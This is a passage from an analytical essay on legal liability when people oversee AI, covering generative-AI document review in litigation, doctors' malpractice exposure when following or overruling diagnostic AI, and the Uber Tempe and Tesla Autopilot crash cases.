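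The subscribers wanted LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. She treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review and required the subscribers to identify a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. The size of the collection, 204,444 documents, did not meet that requirement. The order does not bind other judges, but ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* reports that Peck, now retired from the bench, considers it the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* cautions that the result may depend on an agreed review protocol.

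The day after Beeler's order, another judge of the same court was more willing to let an opponent check review decisions. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) describes the case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, in which Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10 per cent of documents relevant. The FTC thought they were defining relevance too narrowly, and Uber replied that its search terms were broad. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson saw "no real way to answer that question without data". Following *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 training documents that its reviewers had marked not relevant. If the FTC agreed with all 300 decisions, it could be about 95 per cent confident that reviewers had wrongly rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the training documents they marked not relevant.

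Hixson's approach is better. An opponent who cannot see the rejected documents can rarely point to a specific deficiency, and the figures that Beeler withheld are the ones most likely to reveal one. LinkedIn was already running the tests, so summarizing them would have taken very little extra work. The best argument for Beeler's ruling is that lawsuits would take even longer if each side could investigate the other's searches on a hunch.

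The parties can avoid this dispute by agreeing on the tests beforehand. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports on an agreed order in *James v. Cerebras*. A party using AI must disclose the model and its prompts, and must disclose any later change to a prompt within three business days. It must also sample the documents the AI rejected, and elusion, the share of those documents that are in fact relevant, should not exceed 3 per cent. The order includes a Rule 502(d) term, so producing a privileged document by mistake will not waive privilege.

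The 3 per cent limit is less strict than it sounds. In the worked example, it would allow 3,000 missed documents and recall of only 75 per cent. With a million rejects and the same 9,000 documents found, it would allow 30,000 misses and recall of 23 per cent. Parties who want to limit the share of relevant documents missed should also set a minimum for recall.

### Why a brief is different

Rule 11 also requires a reasonable inquiry, yet nobody would accept a brief in which only 90 per cent of the cases were real. A lawyer who cites a case tells the judge that it exists, whereas a lawyer who produces documents does not promise to have found them all. Courts have always known that human searchers miss some.

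A brief is also much easier to check. Someone can look up nine citations in an afternoon, so leaving any out saves too little time to be justified. Sampling would not work well either. If one of the nine is false and the lawyer checks three at random, she has a two-in-three chance of missing it.

Mistakes in document review and legal research also harm different people. When Creative Pipe's privilege search failed, the company itself suffered. An invented case wastes the time of a judge and an opponent who had no say in how the lawyer did her research, and it may mislead later courts if it gets into a judgment. A missed document also hurts the opponent, who may never learn that it exists. But the opponent can negotiate the search method, question witnesses and perhaps get a copy from someone else. Sampling is therefore fairer when the opponent can see the results, which is another reason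 to doubt the refusal in *Schulte*.

### Objections to sampling

A random sample can measure common errors well but is likely to miss rare ones. Suppose the 100,000 rejected documents include one email in which an executive admits to fraud. A random sample of 1,500 has a 1.5 per cent chance of containing it. Even if there were ten such emails, the chance of seeing at least one would be only about 14 per cent. The estimate of 90 per cent recall could therefore be accurate even if the review had missed the most important document in the case.

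Peck said that finding one "hot" document in the final sample might mean retraining the software, while finding several that added nothing might not. That helps only if the sample includes the hot document. Lawyers can improve their chances by searching separately for particular people, dates and events, or by stratified sampling, which divides the rejected documents into groups and takes more from the riskier ones. An overseer who samples an AI agent's actions can miss rare but serious errors in the same way.

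A sample also measures only the collection it is drawn from. LinkedIn applied search terms before running its AI tool, so a sample of the documents the tool rejected would not show what the search terms had excluded. If the terms let through half of the relevant documents and the tool then found 90 per cent of those, overall recall would be 45 per cent.

The party that would benefit if damaging evidence stayed hidden is usually the one that judges the sample, and its lawyers may apply the same narrow idea of relevance that they gave the machine. Letting the opponent examine some of the decisions partly remedies this, whether a machine or a person made them. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports that, in separate litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, a judge let Uber audit samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity to test their lawyers' decisions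 about what was relevant.

Finally, a test can come too late to be useful. The FTC also asked Hixson to raise Uber's recall target from 75 to 85 per cent. He refused because the change was no longer practical with the documents due in 11 days.

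## Doctors who follow or overrule a diagnostic AI

A lawyer can defend a document search that missed some evidence by showing that the search worked well overall. Showing that a diagnostic AI works well overall helps a doctor less, because a malpractice court asks what she should have done for one particular patient.

Suppose someone arrives at a hospital with signs of a stroke. A drug can dissolve a clot that is blocking the blood supply to the brain, but the same drug can be disastrous if the brain is bleeding. A radiologist checks a scan for bleeding, helped by an AI tool that marks scans as normal or abnormal. She can follow or overrule the tool, which may be right or wrong.

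If she follows a correct result or overrules a mistaken one, the patient gets the right treatment and usually has nothing to sue over. Nearly all claims will come from the other two outcomes. She might accept an all-clear although the scan shows a bleed, or dismiss a warning that was correct. (She might also accept a false alarm, and the patient would then go without a drug that could have helped.)

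### Custom and responsible opinion

American courts have traditionally judged doctors by custom. A doctor must use the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have, and expert witnesses tell the jury what normal practice is (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Some states now ask instead what a reasonable doctor would have done, which leaves the jury freer to criticise the custom.

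To decide whether a doctor was negligent, English courts rely on two cases, which Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* applies to AI. In *Bolam* (1957), a doctor gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the patient suffered fractures. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, and the jury found for the hospital. In *Bolitho* (1998), the House of Lords added that a court can reject expert opinion that has no logical basis.

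| Outcome | American custom-based test | *Bolam* and *Bolitho* |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI, which is right | Usually no claim | Usually no claim |
| Overrules the AI, which is wrong | Usually no claim | Usually no claim |
| Follows the AI, which is wrong | Not negligent if doctors would normally have accepted the result, but risky if the treatment was unusual | Not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have relied on the result and had a logical reason to |
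| Overrules the AI, which is right | Not negligent if a doctor of normal skill could have reached the same view | Not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have overruled the result and had a logical reason to |

The English test makes it easier for early adopters to defend themselves, because the responsible body of doctors supporting their practice can be a minority. Under a pure custom test, an American doctor would find it harder to defend following an AI's unusual advice, since most of her colleagues would have done something else.

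Neither test makes the machine's answer the standard. A radiologist who overrules a correct warning is not negligent just because the warning was correct. But the warning was about a specific scan, so experts will expect her to have looked at it again. If she dismissed the warning without doing so, she may even have been reckless, depending on how often the tool raises false alarms.

### How jurors judge the doctor

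American juries decide many malpractice cases that go to trial, and they may not apply the tests as lawyers expect. Tobia and colleagues tested this in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted a system called Oncology-AI about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose.

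The treatment always harmed the patient, so a doctor who accepted the advice had followed a bad recommendation, and one who rejected it had turned down a good one. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks and a few others.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the courts appoint. The average ratings were:

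| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The doctor gave each dose in two of the four versions, once with the AI's support and once against its advice. In 2020 the AI's support added 1.22 points to the Americans' rating, whichever dose the doctor gave, but in 2023 it added only 0.42. Opinions of AI may well have shifted, though the two samples may also have differed in other ways. In Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, said that perceptions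 of AI, and their effect on human liability, are changing quickly.

These results count against the prediction that malpractice law will discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Participants did not rate doctors more favorably for rejecting such advice. But they gave ratings rather than verdicts, heard no opposing experts, and did not deliberate with other jurors.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people for verdicts in two lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the other a chest abnormality. Some participants heard nothing about AI, and the rest learned what an AI tool had found and, in some versions, how often it was wrong.

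In every version of the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleed. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient.

Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, a third of participants who were told its false omission rate (the share of its all-clears that are wrong) sided with the patient, compared with half of those who were not told. Bernstein's explanation is that people assume AI is perfect until they hear otherwise. Alternatively, a low rate may have suggested that the bleed was unusually hard to see.

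Jurors need such figures because a warning from a good tool can still usually be wrong. Imagine a tool that finds 90 per cent of bleeds and correctly clears 95 per cent of healthy scans. If 100 scans in 10,000 show a bleed, it flags 90 of those and 495 healthy ones. The share of its warnings that are correct is

90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15 per cent

A radiologist who overruled one of these warnings would usually be right. But the jury sees only the case in which she was wrong, and unless it is told how often the warnings are false, it may well think she ignored one that was almost certainly correct.

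How the radiologist works also affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. When he had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when he had read it both before and after. He missed the bleed twice in the second scenario, but his first reading showed that he had made his own judgement.

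### Reasons to defer and to keep no record

If jurors punish doctors mainly for overruling a correct machine, doctors have a reason to stop overruling machines. Suppose a radiologist believes an AI's warning is false, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that she is wrong. A further test would cost $500, and a missed finding would cause $300,000 of harm. The expected harm is $300, less than the price of the test, so the Hand formula does not require it. But she orders the test anyway, because someone else pays for it and she would face the lawsuit. If she does this for 1,000 patients, they or their insurers spend $500,000 to avoid $300,000 of expected harm.

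Deferring to the tool helps patients when it is better than the doctor, but fear of a lawsuit pushes doctors to defer whether the tool is good or bad. In the stroke case, a false alarm could also deprive the patient of the clot-dissolving drug.

The verdicts also give doctors and hospitals a reason to keep no record of what the AI found. In Bernstein's brain case, jurors sided with the radiologist nearly 20 percentage points more often when they heard nothing about AI than when they learned that it had found the bleed. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer can use them as evidence. A hospital might be tempted to save the AI's result only when the radiologist agrees with it.

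Courts can remove much of that temptation. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that English judges may draw inferences against a defendant who left the facts uncertain by failing to keep records, or may treat the patient's evidence more generously. A missing result could then damage the defence as much as a recorded warning. The simplest rule for a hospital is to save every result automatically, along with the reading the radiologist made before seeing it. These records would also show how often she had been right to overrule the tool, which is the evidence she would most need in her defence.

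### How often clinicians follow a wrong machine

Legal incentives add to a bias that clinicians already have. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. These results probably overstate the danger in a hospital, because the researchers planted the errors and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often. They still show that expertise only partly protects doctors from being misled by a wrong suggestion.

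Later evidence is mixed. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes an experiment with short primary care cases in which the participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The article contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on a simulated study of 223 health professionals, apparently the same one, in which wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without it.

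*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world randomised trial, compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot before the consultation with the notes of doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which the researchers call compelling evidence against direct copying. But we can learn little from this about what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong, because if it was usually right, doctors who copied it and doctors who thought for themselves would have written similar notes.

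In a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, cited in Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), forty clinicians looked for ruptured knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made when using AI. Bauer treats this as a failure of human oversight, but the figure is a share of errors, not of scans. If AI cut errors from 20 to 4 in every 100 scans, and automation bias caused 2 of those 4, the bias would account for half the errors even though patients were much better off.

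Warnings and explanations do not reliably stop doctors from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that explanations did not fully undo the harm from a biased model, and recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first. Mock jurors favoured the same precaution, so it may be safer for the doctor as well as the patient, though it takes longer.

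Automation bias also complicates the legal tests. If most competent radiologists would have accepted a wrong all-clear from the AI, a test based on professional custom may excuse a radiologist who did the same. An English court could still use *Bolitho* to ask whether there was any logical reason to skip an independent reading. Expert witnesses may find it hard to give fair evidence on either test because they already know where the bleed is.

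### The UK taskforce's statement

Few English courts have dealt with harm from AI, so lawyers have tried to work out the answers in advance. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, released *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* on 7 July 2026 (4 Pump Court, *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement, which covers harm that nobody caused deliberately.

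The statement does not bind any court, as Mills & Reeve point out, and its drafters warn readers not to treat it as legal advice. It may still influence judges, since in 2019 a High Court judge adopted the taskforce's earlier analysis of whether cryptocurrency is property.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce treats AI as a tool, so a radiologist owes her patient the same duty of care with or without it. The requirements of that duty are "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", as quoted in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), and a court will need expert evidence to decide them. The Taskforce thinks it is likely to be negligent to use an AI system without investigating whether it suits the task, or to fail to oversee its output. A professional who does not understand the tool well enough will also struggle to show that she used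 it with reasonable care.

A radiologist can do all this and still rely on a wrong result. Clyde & Co expect her to argue that she was not negligent because her reliance was reasonable, and if that argument succeeds, the claim against her fails. A hospital patient may still have a remedy, because an NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, owes patients a duty it cannot pass on to anyone else. A&O Shearman explain that the trust could therefore be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

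The patient could also sue the developer. A company that makes a specialised imaging tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool probably made harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. A strict product liability claim is less promising because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not fit well with software that is not part of a physical product. The Act may cover a scanner with AI built in, but probably not a chatbot that a doctor consults. The Law Commission is reviewing this.

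This division of responsibility seems fair. The doctor must do what one person can do in a consultation, and the hospital that chose the tool must compensate the patient when that is not enough. The statement is less helpful on how much oversight is needed, and clinicians will need more specific guidance from their professional bodies.

### When a doctor should have used AI

The taskforce also thinks a professional can be negligent for not using AI. Its example is a radiologist who fails to use a system that is effective at finding cancerous tumours.

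The idea that failing to adopt a new device can be negligent goes back at least to *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. With working radios, the crews would have heard a weather report in time to shelter, but most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable. He wrote that an entire industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

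This rule has mostly not applied to American doctors, because under a custom-based test the profession sets its own standard. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's Supreme Court relied on *The T.J. Hooper* to hold eye doctors negligent for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Courts have more room to rule this way in states that have adopted the reasonable-doctor standard. In England, *Bolitho* similarly lets a judge ask whether doctors had a logical reason to go without the tool.

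A diagnostic AI carries more risk than the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, which the tug owners could buy cheaply and use to hear forecasts without harm. It produces false alarms, can distract a good radiologist and may work badly on patients unlike those in its training data. A&O Shearman note that professionals normally choose their own tools, and expect liability only where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome. *The T.J. Hooper* is a good guide once a tool has been shown to work on similar patients and the hospital already has it. Before then, a radiologist has a logical reason to wait. If the hospital never bought the tool, any claim should be against the hospital.

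In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz asks whether a system's better average results should create new duties for clinicians. She answers by distinguishing transparency before a hospital deploys a tool from transparency about its results afterwards. This seems a better starting point than accuracy alone, because a doctor who is required to use a tool is not necessarily required to follow its recommendations.

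The patient must also prove that using AI would have made a difference. If the tool catches 40 per cent of the tumours that radiologists miss, that figure alone does not show that it would probably have caught hers. Causation is easier to prove with scans than with most evidence, because an expert can run the tool on the stored image, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is much harder to recreate. The expert would need the version available at the time, since a later one might find a tumour that the earlier one would have missed.

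### Checking what the doctor cannot see

Oversight usually means the doctor looks at the scan herself. But a hospital may want a tool because it detects patterns that people cannot see. Htin argues that a clinician cannot verify such a result with her own senses, so the burden of that precaution approaches infinity. On that view, either the Hand formula cannot be applied or she is not negligent under it.

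A radiologist can check a diagnostic tool's finding even if she cannot see the feature the tool detected. If it reports a tumour that she cannot find, she can order a different kind of scan or a biopsy of the tissue, neither of which depends on the tool. She can also check that the image belongs to the right patient and is of a type the tool was built to read. An all-clear is harder to test, because she cannot biopsy a tumour without knowing where it is. She then has to rely on her own reading, the patient's symptoms and the tool's false omission rate (the share of its all-clears that are wrong).

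Doctors cannot independently check some AI results when they receive them. If a tool predicts that a woman with a normal mammogram has a high risk of cancer within five years, her doctor cannot confirm the prediction by examining her. But the hospital can test the tool on old mammograms from patients whose later health is known. The doctor can then tell the patient how often such predictions come true and offer more frequent screening.

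Average accuracy is not enough for this. Suppose a tool finds 95 per cent of cancers in a group that accounts for nine-tenths of all cases, but only 60 per cent in the remaining tenth. Its overall rate is

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent

A doctor who relies on that figure for a patient in the smaller group will be far too confident in an all-clear. She needs the figure for that group, and often only the hospital or the developer has the data to calculate it.

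## Drivers who supervise automated cars

Someone supervising an automated car may have only a few seconds to notice a mistake and correct it, whereas a radiologist can go back to a scan before she signs her report. People also find it very hard to keep watching a machine that seldom needs correcting. After a crash, courts have to decide how to divide the blame between the person who looked away and the company that relied on that person to keep watching.

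### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental system that did all the driving on a mapped route. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the operator, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

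The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

- **About 6 seconds before impact,** Vasquez looked down towards her phone, which was at the bottom of the centre console.
- **5.6 seconds before,** the system detected Herzberg. It classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly.
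- **1.2 seconds before,** the system determined that a crash was imminent. By then it could not stop in time, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften a collision. It relied on Vasquez instead, but sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.
- **About 1 second before,** Vasquez looked up.
- **0.02 seconds before,** she began to steer left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

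Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, and Tempe police calculated that she had spent nearly a third of the drive looking down.

The NTSB does not assign legal fault. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. It also listed contributing factors, including Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It criticized Uber much more extensively, finding that the company had not properly assessed the risks of its system, had supervised its operators poorly and had done too little about automation complacency, the tendency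 to stop watching a machine that usually works.

Several of Uber's decisions had removed protections that might have saved Herzberg. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber disabled during tests. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, its braking system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of them. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

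### Charges against the operator alone

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a road safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the county attorney there, Sheila Polk, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. She made this decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. She sent the case back to Maricopa County for a decision about Vasquez.

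A grand jury charged Vasquez in 2020 with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to KTNV. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes it, her conviction becomes a misdemeanour.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which is a less serious crime than negligent homicide but requires a more blameworthy state of mind. Under Arizona's definitions, which follow the Model Penal Code, negligent homicide requires only that a person failed to notice a serious risk, while endangerment requires recklessness, meaning that the person noticed the risk and disregarded it. Endangerment is less serious because it punishes someone for creating a danger, whether or not anyone dies. Vasquez's admission was probably accurate, since a person who starts watching a show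 while she is being paid to watch the road has very likely noticed the risk. But plea bargains depend on what both sides will accept, and no jury decided what she was thinking.

Private drivers have faced similar charges. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it. The car left a freeway, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. In *People v. Riad*, prosecutors charged Riad with vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, but Tesla faced no charges. A Tesla engineer testified that the sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel, but that nobody had touched the brake in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest, which means he accepted conviction without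 admitting guilt, and received two years' probation in 2023.

Riad's car registered him as supervising it if he had a hand on the wheel. A court would require more than that, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

A criminal court could not have divided the blame by percentage in either case. It decides only whether the defendant committed the offence, and other people's carelessness is a defence only if it means the defendant did not legally cause the harm. Two people can each be fully guilty of the same death, but a court can convict both only if prosecutors charge both. Shared fault can still affect the sentence, which may help explain why Vasquez and Riad both avoided prison.

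### Benavides v. Tesla

Civil courts can divide blame, as a federal jury in Miami did in August 2025. The facts of the case come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued shortly before the trial.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would no longer brake. About a minute later he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon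 Angulo, was badly injured.

McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second, that gave him

1,000 ÷ 91 ≈ 11 seconds

to stop. He also accepted that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and that spotting stop signs was his job.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, yet it neither braked nor sounded a warning. Tesla had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" in the three months McGee had owned the car, which issues one when a driver keeps ignoring its warnings to pay attention. A strikeout was supposed to disable Autopilot for the rest of the drive, but McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash, and one more chime would have triggered another.

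The families argued that Autopilot was defective because it let drivers behave like this. Tesla said in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. Drivers could not use Cadillac's rival system on roads it was not designed for. Tesla replied that the driver of such a car is always responsible for it, and that people dropped phones and ran stop signs long before Autopilot existed. The families' own experts conceded that McGee might have crashed without it.

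Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury decide whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The victims in *Benavides* were bystanders who had neither chosen to use Autopilot nor used it carelessly.

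### How the jury divided the blame

The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) breaks down the compensation, which came to $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's part was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility for harm into percentages and adjusts what each person pays or receives. This replaced an older common-law rule that gave nothing to an injured person who had been even slightly careless. A pedestrian who suffers $100,000 of harm and is 20 per cent to blame now typically recovers $80,000. Courts use the same method to divide damages among several wrongdoers.

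Legal systems differ over who bears the loss when one wrongdoer cannot pay. In Florida, each wrongdoer normally owes only its own percentage of the damages, so the victims could not collect the $86.43 million share of McGee, who had settled with them before the trial, from Tesla. In England, each wrongdoer who caused the same damage is liable to the victim for all of it and can then claim a contribution from the others. The English rule is better for an injured bystander, because few drivers have tens of millions of pounds, but it is harder on a company that a court finds only one-third responsible.

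The percentages are less exact than they look. No evidence could show that McGee's share was 67 per cent rather than 60, and the jury had to compare two different things, a driver's carelessness and a product defect, for which liability is strict. Still, a rough division seems better than either blaming McGee for everything or excusing him completely.

### The punitive award

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. It could do so only if clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than the rest of the verdict required, showed that Tesla was guilty of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Hanson Bridgett explains that intentional misconduct meant knowing that the conduct was wrong and very likely to cause injury, and going ahead anyway. Gross negligence, much of which other courts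 would call recklessness, meant conduct so reckless or careless that it showed "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights.

The jury gave McGee twice Tesla's share of responsibility for the crash but awarded punitive damages against Tesla. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the percentages divide responsibility for the harm, while the punitive award depends on how badly Tesla itself behaved. Tesla had years to think about inattentive drivers, far longer than the few seconds McGee had to think about his phone, although his 23 strikeouts suggest that he had been running the same risk for months.

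Whether McGee was reckless in the subjective sense depends partly on what he expected the car to do. He testified that he thought it would stop for a parked car. If he believed that, he was less aware of the danger than a driver in an ordinary car would have been. A company that encourages such a belief may therefore reduce its customers' blame and increase its own. The evidence that Tesla encouraged McGee's belief was mixed. He had probably watched a video of people using the car hands-free, but nobody showed that he had seen Tesla's boldest advertising.

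The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, argues in a brief supporting Tesla that punitive damages were unavailable because Autopilot met industry standards, Tesla kept trying to reduce misuse, and someone else was mainly to blame. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash.

*Banner* is a serious obstacle for the victims. The argument about McGee's share is weaker, because a company can behave outrageously and still contribute less to a crash than the driver. McGee's record also makes Tesla's efforts to reduce misuse less impressive. A driver could cancel the penalty for inattention by parking for a moment, and one of the families' experts suggested locking such drivers out for a week instead. That would have annoyed some customers but otherwise cost Tesla little, and the Hand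 formula favours such precautions.

The size of the award is more open to challenge. Florida usually caps punitive damages at three times compensation, and the parties disagree about which figure to triple. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation is $127.71 million, which would make the award more than $72 million too high. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, which would put the award well within the cap. The Washington Legal Foundation cites a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that used the compensation left after dividing fault. That approach seems right in principle, because the larger figure would base Tesla's punishment partly on McGee's carelessness.

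In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

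### Why supervisors stop watching

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment on the attention of wartime radar operators. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in small steps, and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. Although they were awake, trying and had nothing else to do, their detection rate fell by 10 to 15 per cent within the first half-hour.

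Drivers who use driver assistance get bored, and they also come to trust the car as uneventful trips add up. A driver who looks away usually learns that looking away is safe. Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reported a four-week trial in 2021 in which 20 people drove cars with different levels of assistance. Those whose cars could steer within a lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. Once they were used to the feature, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The sample was small, but the drivers knew they were being filmed and may have been more careful than usual.

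This tendency is related to the automation bias that affects radiologists, though a driver who isn't looking doesn't evaluate what the machine does at all. It also means that drivers can become worse supervisors as the machine improves. Suppose a car needs its driver to intervene once in 1,000 hours, and the driver misses one emergency in ten. The car will crash about once in 10,000 hours. An improved version needs intervention only once in 10,000 hours, but its driver has relaxed and now misses half of the emergencies, so it will crash about once in 20,000 hours. Crashes are half as frequent, but after each one an investigator is more likely to find that the driver was not watching.

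Companies can counter drivers' inattention by monitoring their eyes, keeping a second person in the car or locking out drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. After Herzberg's death, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring attention in real time.

### The moral crumple zone

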